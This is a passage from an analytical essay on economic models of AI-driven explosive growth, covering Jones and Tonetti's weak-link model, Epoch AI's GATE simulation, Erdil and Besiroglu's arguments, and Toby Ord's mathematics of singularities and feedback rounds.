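Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms not only rearrange existing tasks but also hand some of them over to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This is a good reason to doubt values near 1, but it doesn't show that σ is 0.3. With cognitive work at a third of GDP, output rises by 19% if σ is 0.3 and about 2.6-fold if σ is 0.7. Davidson's two thirds and the 0.37 implied by Benjamin Jones's calculation both lie between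 these two values of σ.

The other evidence comes from computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers substituted easily for other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. The fall suggests an elasticity of substitution below 1.

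The fall in computers' share doesn't suggest an elasticity of substitution (σ) as low as 0.3, though. Suppose computing power became a hundred times cheaper after 2000. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.2%. The actual drop was much smaller, and would require a σ of about 0.9. Jones and Tonetti can explain the difference, because computers also took over new tasks during those years. But the data on computers alone can't show whether σ was low and automation rapid, or σ was high and there was hardly any automation. With a σ of 0.9, infinite productivity in tasks that make up a third of GDP would multiply output by 38.

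The value of σ may also change. Every estimate comes from an economy in which machines did some tasks and people did others. Nobody has observed how firms would reorganise if one kind of work became almost free. They would probably find more substitutes over thirty years than over three.

### Faster automation and ways round a bottleneck

Some critics accept the weak-link model but reject its dates. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who reviewed Jones and Tonetti's paper, expects robots able to do general human work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and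 also objects that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of tasks.

Even the computer scenario is far from this forecast. It begins with firms automating about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate halving them takes 17 years. Jones and Tonetti call their two scenarios extremes, but the faster one is extreme only relative to what machines have already done. If general-purpose robots arrive in 2030, their model predicts much faster growth.

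The blog's evidence for that date is weaker. It relies on the growing length of computer tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, and assumes that physical work will follow. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since the American defence agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. He also notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job.

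Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. This is only partly right, because the formula applies to any essential input. A shortage of energy can hold back an economy of robots just as a shortage of nurses can hold back ours. But robots can build power stations, so investment can relieve a shortage of energy in a way that it can't relieve a shortage of people.

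In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) instead criticises the model's structure. In the model, all research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, and the reward for doing so would rise as those tasks took up more of the economy. Part of this effect is already in the historical data, since firms had the same incentive to automate expensive work before AI. But a model with one stock of ideas can't show whether that incentive will become much stronger.

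Firms can also get around a bottleneck without speeding up the workers who do the task. A string quartet still needs four players, but a recording of one performance can reach millions of people. Jones and Tonetti would count the recording as a new way of doing an old task, so their model allows for such inventions. But it assumes that these inventions will keep arriving in the pattern that fits the past, with the hardest tasks automated last.

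Coey also suggests that AI might help people with the weak links instead of replacing them. A good AI assistant may let a nurse look after more patients even if it can't do the nursing. The model leaves little room for this, because each task uses either machines or people, and people improve by only 0.5% a year. That figure is a guess, and it sets the growth rate in the scenario where people keep some tasks for ever. If AI tools raised it to 2%, growth in that scenario would be roughly what Americans are used to.

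Coey also proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. This would change less than it appears to, because the model already counts software that does a person's job as a machine. It would matter if digital workers multiplied much faster than ordinary machines, or could do tasks that other machines can't.

Coey's objection about AI research is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that laboratories buy their research with ordinary output, so research has the same weak links as the rest of the economy and is automated at the same pace. But laboratories may automate the writing and testing of AI software long before anyone automates kindergartens, and the better AI could then help to automate everything else. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues did build a model with separate fields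 of research, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years of full automation in software research. Like Jones and Tonetti's model, it assumes that ideas get harder to find, but it allows AI research to advance faster than the rest of the economy.

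## Epoch AI's models: fast growth through broad automation

In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI research speeds up first and drives growth in the rest of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have described another way for growth to become explosive, in which firms build enormous numbers of AI workers and use them in offices, shops and factories as well as laboratories. This takes a great deal of hardware and investment, but it does not require AI that improves its own software faster and faster, and one version requires no technological progress at all.

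### Why research may matter less than ordinary work

In a 2025 essay for Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the whole economy, not from automating research. Research is a small part of all work, and an AI that could take over a researcher's entire job would need so many abilities that it could do most other jobs too.

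The semi-endogenous model partly supports the argument that fast growth would come more from broad automation than from automating research alone. In the model, automating research alone hardly raised the long-run growth rate, while automating production as well raised it a great deal. But this result uses average returns to research across the whole economy, and the argument would be weaker if returns to AI research are much higher.

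Erdil also argued in 2025 that AI would need several decades to take over all the work people can do remotely. That timeline is compatible with explosive growth, which could begin in the 2040s or 2050s. The same year, he and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch and, with Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They have had a commercial interest in the question since then, though their main paper on explosive growth predates the company.

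### Growth from cheap AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu published that paper in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It gives three reasons why AI that can replace workers might make growth explosive. One is the feedback between research and production, which accelerates growth if doubling all the machines raises output enough.

Another reason leaves research out entirely. Output is Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3, where L now counts both human and AI workers, K is ordinary capital, and technology, A, never improves. Society saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and on ordinary capital. Growth is fastest if 70% of the savings go to AI workers. Once AI workers far outnumber people, and ignoring wear and tear, the figures for the US economy give

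growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

The size of the economy does not appear in this formula, so growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But growth can be very fast, as in these results.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if society saves 20% of output | Growth if society saves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $1,500 | 151% | 302% |

Erdil and Besiroglu use a cost of $15,000. They get this figure by taking a best guess of the computing a human brain does, 10^15 operations a second, and pricing it using Nvidia's H100 chip. A higher estimate of the brain's computing would raise the cost tenfold and reduce growth to 6%. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it falls tenfold in a little over eight years.

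The $15,000 is probably too low even on their own assumptions. It appears to be the cost of running an AI worker for one year, while the formula requires the cost of adding a worker who stays. They put the cost of a chip at $60,000, including three years of electricity, and assume it runs at 40% of its peak speed. That implies about $36,000 per worker, so society would have to save 37% of its output, not 20%, to grow by 30% a year. Wear and tear would raise the required saving rate further. Falling prices would make up the difference in cost in about three years, but the cost of robot bodies could be a bigger problem. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each in the figures they cite, and at that price per worker, a 20% saving rate would produce 8% growth a year.

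Their remaining reason is that even if people keep some tasks forever, the economy may grow explosively in a one-off jump while AI takes over the others. The calculation uses the formula for the gain from perfecting some tasks, but assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI did 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks were 0.5, output would rise a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the rise took less than about 17 years.

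Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument the least, because the supply of AI labour might be quite limited. If AI adds only nine times as much labour as people already provide, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

### Nine objections

The paper then rates how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

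| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Rivalry between countries and falling costs would undermine the restrictions | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | The world could build on about 100 times as much land and use 1,000 times as much energy | 10–33% |
| Automation takes too long | Computing power grows fast enough to complete it within about 40 years | 10–33% |
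| AI is too hard to control or rely on | People would keep some tasks, but probably too few to matter | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Counting free online services would have added only 0.03 points a year to US growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap AI workers might be enough without it | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | They would have to feel this way about a very large share of the economy | 1–10% |
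| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too distant to matter this century | 1–10% |

On regulation, they expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, more than nuclear power. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial methods to itself from the 1780s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The comparison is imperfect because England wanted to use the machines and stop foreigners from copying them, whereas a government that feared AI would restrict its use at home, where enforcement is easier.

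Shortages of land and energy would eventually stop growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether they would do so before growth became explosive. If output needs as much land per dollar as it does now, there is room for it to grow a hundredfold. That would allow about 17 years of 30% growth, but not a singularity, which would need unlimited room.

They also estimated the chance of an obstacle nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since farming began, and in that time it met one major obstacle, when population stopped rising with output. From this they calculated a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up a further tenfold. One past obstacle is very little evidence, and they settled on a lower figure after considering land, energy and physical capital separately. For capital, their precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and at times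 reached 15%, half the rate needed for explosive growth.

One objection to explosive growth is that automation will take too long. If GWP rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 80 years is implausible. Forecasters had suggested that going from AI that noticeably affects the economy to AI that can do everything would take at most a ten-billion-fold increase in the computing used for training. Erdil and Besiroglu expect more hardware, better chips and better software to cover this increase in 30 to 40 years at most.

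They add that growth would be fastest near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output. If σ is 0.61 and AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year, performing each in unlimited amounts, output grows by 2.6% in the first year and by about 5% a year when half the tasks are left. It grows by 31% in the year when the share of tasks left to humans falls from 10% to 9%.

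This final spurt depends on AI taking over the same number of tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for US private business suggest that automation instead slows as fewer tasks remain. Firms automated 22% of all tasks between 1950 and 1975, but only 9% between 2000 and 2023. The share of remaining tasks automated each year hardly changed. If that continues, concentrating people on the tasks still left adds the same amount to growth every year. Erdil and Besiroglu's reply therefore works only if AI breaks with the historical pattern, as AI that could learn any job presumably would.

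Two of their replies conflict. They accept that growth might well not become explosive if unreliable AI leaves people with 25% of tasks and σ is one third. But when they discuss people's preference for human workers, they use the same two numbers and conclude that output would rise about tenfold, enough for explosive growth within a decade. The formula gives an eightfold rise in both cases, and growth would exceed 30% a year only if that rise took less than eight years.

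### Even odds

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, depending on where each objection's probability falls within its range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it more likely that all nine fail. If large numbers of intelligent machines are very good at solving problems, they will find ways round several obstacles at once, and if σ is high, all the objections about leftover human tasks are weak.

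They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33% to 66%, if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives in time. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low, but they also reject high confidence in explosive growth because the forecast applies growth models to conditions where nobody has tested them. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, puts the odds perhaps slightly above even. It names regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the strongest objections.

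The paper is inconsistent about what these odds refer to. Its conclusion gives them for explosive growth once the necessary AI exists, but its introduction gives about even odds of the AI and explosive growth both arriving by 2100. The second outcome is less likely because it requires the AI as well, though a range as wide as 33% to 66% fits both statements.

### How GATE works

Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formulas start from the point where AI can already replace workers. GATE, Epoch's simulation model, starts in 2025 and is meant to cover the whole path to full automation. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an annual cycle.

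1. **Investment.** An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research into better hardware and software. The planner wants to maximise people's wellbeing from consumption over the long run, and in the default version knows exactly how much computing power it takes to automate each task.

2. **Computing power.** The investment buys more and better chips, and the model multiplies their computing power by the efficiency of the software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip designs improve only new ones. At the start, hardware efficiency rises by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70%. Rapid expansion is expensive because chip factories and their suppliers can't grow overnight. Under the default settings, adding half the existing stock of hardware in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding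 as much as the entire stock costs ten times the normal price.

3. **Share of tasks automated.** The planner uses some of the computing power to train AI and the rest to run it. More training enables AI to do more tasks. Beyond a certain starting point, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of tasks, until AI can do everything. If the starting point and full automation were a factor of 100,000 apart, for example, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of the tasks that people did at the start.

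4. **Output.** The computing power left for running AI becomes a stock of AI workers. Difficult tasks need more of it, and the hardest take a billion times as much per worker as the easiest. The model combines all the tasks with a σ below 1, so that those left to people hold back the others, and then combines the result with ordinary capital.

5. **Reinvestment.** Higher output pays for more hardware, research and capital the following year.

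As AI takes over more tasks, labour becomes something that can be accumulated, which drives growth in the model. Total factor productivity stays constant. Models of this type often predict that growth levels off at a high rate after full automation. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model leaves out AI's effect on research in general, which many economists consider its most important effect. The reason is partly technical. If AI could also raise total factor productivity, growth would often become hyperbolic, and the method used to find the planner's best choices struggles when future consumption has no bound. GATE therefore rules out a singularity by design, so its simulations are not evidence that one can't happen.

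GATE does not produce a software intelligence explosion either. Epoch estimates fairly high returns to researchers' efforts, but the input to research in GATE is money, and extra money buys much less than a proportional increase in effort. After this adjustment, the returns to software research (r) are only about 0.44. The model also limits the total improvement in software to a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 (the paper gives both figures). Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy were growing at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year.

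### GATE's predictions and its failures

With GATE's default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated, which is less automation than Potlogea and Ho had expected such growth to require. For growth to become explosive, AI has to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

Growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation when the model combines three optional assumptions that slow it: the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten, believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and cannot move displaced workers to other tasks. Even then, growth becomes explosive around the time of full automation.

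A rough calculation shows why growth in the default version is so fast. Suppose AI takes over 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and the people who used to do them move to the other 70%. With GATE's σ, the economy's effective labour rises 2.5-fold, and output rises by 80% before anyone builds more ordinary capital. Growth is 22% a year if this takes three years and 2% a year if it takes thirty. The 20% figure thus depends mainly on how quickly AI reaches 30% of tasks, and the default simulation reaches that growth rate within a few years.

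The assumption of almost unlimited AI labour also deserves scrutiny. Under GATE's default values, the computing power available in 2025 could provide about a hundred AI workers for every person doing the easiest 30% of tasks, if AI were able to do them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated only 100 million AI workers in total because they assumed each needs as much computing power as a human brain. In GATE, the easiest tasks need tens of millions of times less. There is little evidence on how much computing power AI would need to do real jobs.

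GATE's default settings forecast 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho find implausible. They designed the model to give general insights rather than precise forecasts, but this forecast is one of the few that anyone can check soon.

The forecast for investment is even further from reality. According to GATE, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of GWP. The technical paper puts actual spending on computing hardware at about $200 billion in 2024. Potlogea and Ho explain GATE's figure by noting that the world pays its workers around $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would be worth spending trillions to get sooner.

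With the paper's starting values, the planner would get only about four times as many chips for 125 times the spending, because the cost of hardware rises steeply when the stock expands quickly. Real investors would pay such prices only if they were nearly certain of the result.

Potlogea and Ho tested two explanations for the gap. The first was that AI companies invest less because other people receive much of the benefit from their research. Adding this to the model hardly changed investment in 2025, possibly because it lowers the returns to research but not to hardware. The second was uncertainty about how far automation can go. Adding this had a larger effect, but the planner still invested about 15% of GWP. They also suggest that investors may expect future regulation or high taxes, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may assume that the future will be like the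 past. They could not identify the main cause.

They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because even the uncertain planner assigns a 50% chance to AI being able to do everything, and knows how much computing power this would take. Few investors can have been that confident in 2025.

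Critics say GATE may be too optimistic because it leaves out the difficulty of building robots and the time businesses need to adopt new technology, or too cautious because it leaves out most of what AI could do for research. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about growth but only moderately confident. They think it would be unreasonable, for example, to put the probability that growth will exceed 30% a year by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%. This excludes only the most extreme positions. It is compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, for example, which covers ten years and could be right even if explosive growth comes later.

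### Why GATE and the weak-link model disagree

GATE combines tasks with the same formula as Jones and Tonetti's model, and both assume that slow tasks hold back fast ones. Yet growth exceeds 20% a year within a few years in GATE, while in Jones and Tonetti's model it reaches 2.5% by 2075 if past patterns continue. Despite its slower forecast, only Jones and Tonetti's model allows a singularity, because it includes research that raises productivity throughout the economy.

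Some of the difference comes from σ, which is about 0.61 in GATE (a substitution parameter, ρ, of −0.65) and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. A review by Knoblach and colleagues found long-run values of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, and GATE's builders chose a value near the middle of the equivalent range for ρ. The table shows the gains that different values imply if nobody changes jobs.

| Source of the value | σ | Output if one third of GDP becomes infinitely productive | Output if 90% of GDP does |
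|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 1.2 times current output | 2.7 times |
| Benjamin Jones (implied) | 0.37 | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Knoblach and colleagues, lowest | 0.45 | 1.4 times | 6.6 times |
| GATE | 0.61 | 1.9 times | 35 times |
| Davidson | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 100 times |
| Knoblach and colleagues, highest | 0.87 | 15 times | 4.9 million times |

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at one third of GDP. If the people who used to do that work move to the remaining jobs, the number of workers there doubles while the number of machines stays the same. Output then rises to 2.5 times its current level with GATE's σ and to 1.5 times with Jones and Tonetti's.

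Knoblach and colleagues measured how easily capital substitutes for labour, not how easily one task substitutes for another. If Jones and Tonetti are right that such measurements are upper limits for σ, GATE's value is probably too high. But a lower σ alone would not make the two forecasts agree. GATE lets users choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2, which includes Jones and Tonetti's −2.3, and Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration.

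The pace of automation matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds x/(1 − σ) to annual labour productivity growth, because people concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Added growth with σ = 0.3 | Added growth with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US private business since 1950) | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
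| 4% (Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario) | 5.7 points | 10 points |
| 11% (30% of tasks in three years) | 16 points | 28 points |

Doubling σ at the historical pace adds about two percentage points to growth. Raising the pace from 1.7% to 11% adds more than 13 points, even with the lower σ.

The supply of machine labour also grows much faster in GATE. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. In GATE, better chips and software together more than double the useful computing a dollar buys in the first year, and the planner also buys far more chips.

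Jones and Tonetti's pace of automation comes from seventy years in which engineers had to design a new machine for almost every task. GATE's comes from assuming that one general technology can do more and more tasks as computing power grows, and that firms use it as soon as it is worthwhile. If AI turns out to be that general but firms take thirty years to adopt it for the first 30% of tasks, growth would be close to what rich countries have now, even with GATE's σ.

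## Feedback that takes time: acceleration without a singularity

Slow adoption holds growth down for decades in several of the models above, but it doesn't rule out a singularity later. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looks at delays inside the feedback loop. He objects that a singularity would require the generation time, the length of each round of AI improving AI, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be extremely fast without that.

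### Between exponential growth and a singularity

Models of AI improving itself usually rely on the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a positive constant, and p is 1 + B in the earlier hyperbolic equation. Growth is therefore exponential if p is 1, and any higher p gives a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose observation about easy and hard tasks Jones and Tonetti rely on, worked out how the date depends on the exponent. When A starts at 1 and k is 1, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, puts the singularity 1 unit of time away for an exponent of 2, 10 units away for 1.1, and 100 units away for 1.01. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity recedes, but it never disappears.

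Ord points out that this all-or-nothing choice comes from the form of the equation. A different equation gives growth of an intermediate kind:

dA/dt = A log A

A never becomes infinite because it would have to square itself infinitely many times, and each squaring takes the same amount of time. The growth rate, log A, itself grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units of time. Doubling log A squares A, so going from 10 to 100 takes 0.69 units, and going from 100 to 10,000 takes another 0.69.

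Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. An economy grows this way if its growth rate rises by a fixed percentage every year. The fully automated version of Solow's economy did, growing 10% in one year and 10.1% in the next.

The table compares three equations that start from the same size and growth rate. The middle equation is Moravec's version of A log A, with a 1 added so that growth can start from A = 1.

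| Time | Exponential: dA/dt = A | Doubly exponential: dA/dt = A(1 + log A) | Hyperbolic: dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 20 | about 190 million | – |

Moravec also found that squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back, at time 1. By Ord's general test for such cases, an equation has a singularity if the times needed for each small gain in A, from its current value to infinity, add up to a finite total.

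To explain how the logarithm could arise, Ord imagines that A is the number of AI researchers and that each learns a little from all the others, so that individual productivity rises with the logarithm of the total. A researcher among a million would then be twice as productive as one among a thousand. Ord later found that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same equation for the same reason, and had doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil did most to popularise the word "singularity", but he does not predict one in the mathematical sense. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects growth rates that look vertical to an ordinary human but stay finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective". He thinks the whole universe could support at most about 10^90 calculations a second.

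On its own, the A log A case is a narrow exception. Ord concedes that a little duplicated research, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could push growth out of the range between exponential and singular. He would have treated the case as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each round of feedback takes.

### Progress in rounds

In a differential equation, every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. This simplification is often harmless. If a microphone is 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which hardly anyone would notice. Rounds of AI development can last months or years, so the steps matter much more.

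Suppose that each round adds A² to A:

A → A + A²

Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then more than 3 million. It roughly squares each round, so its growth is doubly exponential. If a round takes a year, A is 2 at the end of the first year, by which time the continuous version, dA/dt = A², has reached infinity.

The difference comes entirely from compounding. If the developers split the year into ten rounds, each adding a tenth of A² to A, A ends the year at 6.1. With a hundred rounds, it ends at about 30. It becomes infinite only if they fit infinitely many rounds into the year. Compounding matters far less in a bank account, where 100% annual interest turns $1 into $2 if the bank pays it once a year and only $2.72 if the bank compounds it continuously.

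With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. This remains true if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds sum to a finite time and the gains from them sum to infinity. Rounds lasting 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on fail the condition on time, because their total length grows without limit, though very slowly (it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten years). Rounds that halve in length every time meet it. The condition on gains is easier to meet, since adding 1 to A in every round is enough.

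Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters to whether there is a singularity. In the first, the length of round n shrinks as 1/n and every round multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In the second, the length shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity about 100 years away if the first round takes a year. Ten years in, A has risen by only about ten in the second example, while in the first it has long since passed any number that anyone could write out. For most practical purposes, the process without a singularity is more explosive. The theorem is about whether A becomes infinite in a finite time, and it reveals little about how large A gets in the meantime.

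### Solomonoff's and Moravec's early models

The clearest example of shrinking rounds is Ord's simplified version of a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In it, computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. Once their speed has doubled, the AI does this research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

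Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is continuous, and its timing depends on spending. Computing costs halve every four years while people do the research, and the pace of improvement is proportional to the combined number of human and artificial computer scientists. The model starts when 10,000 machines, each equal to a human brain, would cost $100 million. If society then spends $10 million a year on such machines, the equations reach infinity in about 11 years. They take 4.6 years at ten times that spending and 21.5 years at a tenth of it.

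He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and the assumption he trusted least was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He still expected a scientific community at least a hundred times as large as the human one within those 11 years.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) presents a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a constant factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, in proportion to their speed, then speed A follows dA/dt = A² and reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec thought the assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened it, the model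 still produced a singularity if speed rose with the square of knowledge, but only exponential growth if speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superhuman AI, had used a similar example in which the first doubling took eighteen months. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the example an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever. He also thought it was pessimistic in one way, because it made AI faster but not smarter.

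### How short a round can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring the generation time anywhere near zero. Some kinds of feedback are inherently slow. Replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips could take decades. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months to improve anything because someone has to train a new model with it. Experiments also take time to run.

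Other loops are very short. An AI agent might take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. He has no measurements to support this judgement, although it is hard to see how rewriting the instructions could substitute indefinitely for a better model.

A minimum generation time changes Solomonoff's example a great deal. In the table, each round still doubles the speed of computers, and rounds halve in length until they reach that minimum.

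| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years (start = 1) | Speed after 5 years | Growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | Doubles every year |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 16-fold a year |
| 1 month | 64 | about 260,000 | about 4,100-fold a year |
| No limit | infinite | – | – |

If there is any limit to how short a round of feedback can be, growth eventually stops accelerating and becomes exponential, though the rate can be far higher than before. The length of the shortest round, whether a month or a year, affects later growth much more than whether the original curve implied a singularity.

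Ord sketches an intelligence explosion along these lines. At first human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but much faster, and finally levels off near a ceiling. That ceiling might be below the limits of physics, set by the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or by a lack of training data on subjects people rarely write about.

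The middle stage of this scenario depends on every round improving AI by the same percentage. If the percentage rises from round to round, as it does in A → A + A², growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed generation time, until something else limits it. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth is eventually linear. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will stop accelerating.

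The same arithmetic applies to GWP, where the lags are longer because investment takes time to become factories and power stations. On the hyperbolic path with a B of 0.55 and current growth of 3%, growth passes 30% a year after about 55 years. If the feedback instead works in rounds of one year, this takes about 58 years. With ten-year rounds it takes a little over a century, so lags of a decade would delay explosive growth by about fifty years but not prevent it. These figures are only illustrative, because the history Roodman used to estimate B already includes whatever lags the economy had.

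Ord's result does not contradict the more careful claims by people who model intelligence explosions. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. That requires several quick rounds, not infinitely many. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered AI that shortens its own training time and did not suggest this could continue indefinitely. Forethought, which published much of this modelling, also published Ord's paper.

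His argument does count against taking literally the date at which a model reaches infinity, including in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, where that date falls within six years of full automation in software research. In a simple hyperbola with a B of 1 and a singularity six years away, A has grown 24-fold when three months remain and 72-fold when one month remains. If a round of feedback takes about as long as the time remaining, the curve's predictions become doubtful from roughly that point, though a 72-fold increase in six years would still be remarkable.

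Ord does not think growth without a singularity would be safe, either. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Measuring an explosion in progress

Measurements can't settle which kind of growth is under way, because the answer depends on how growth behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. Suppose some index of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the index increases about 310-fold in a year but is still finite at every later date. A modeller who uses kA^p would nevertheless take the first three months as evidence of a singularity, because in that equation all growth faster than exponential leads to one.

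Ord accepts that returns to research above the threshold for acceleration are some evidence for an explosion, and that returns below it are some evidence against one. But this evidence is limited because the returns may change as AI improves, and because a small error in estimating them could change the conclusion when the true value is close to the threshold. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

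Ord also worries about what A stands for. In most recent economic models it is the efficiency of software, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour that a given set of chips can supply. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But there is no agreed numerical scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating of players, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

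Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can thus depend on the choice of scale. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But it can still disappear if one scale reaches infinity where the other stays finite. For example, engineers might measure an AI system by the average number of tasks it completes per mistake. As its success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, that number goes from about 10 to 100 to 1,000. At 100% the number is infinite, but this only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

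Something similar is true of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work METR tests. An AI system could achieve that and still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

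## Does economic history show accelerating growth?

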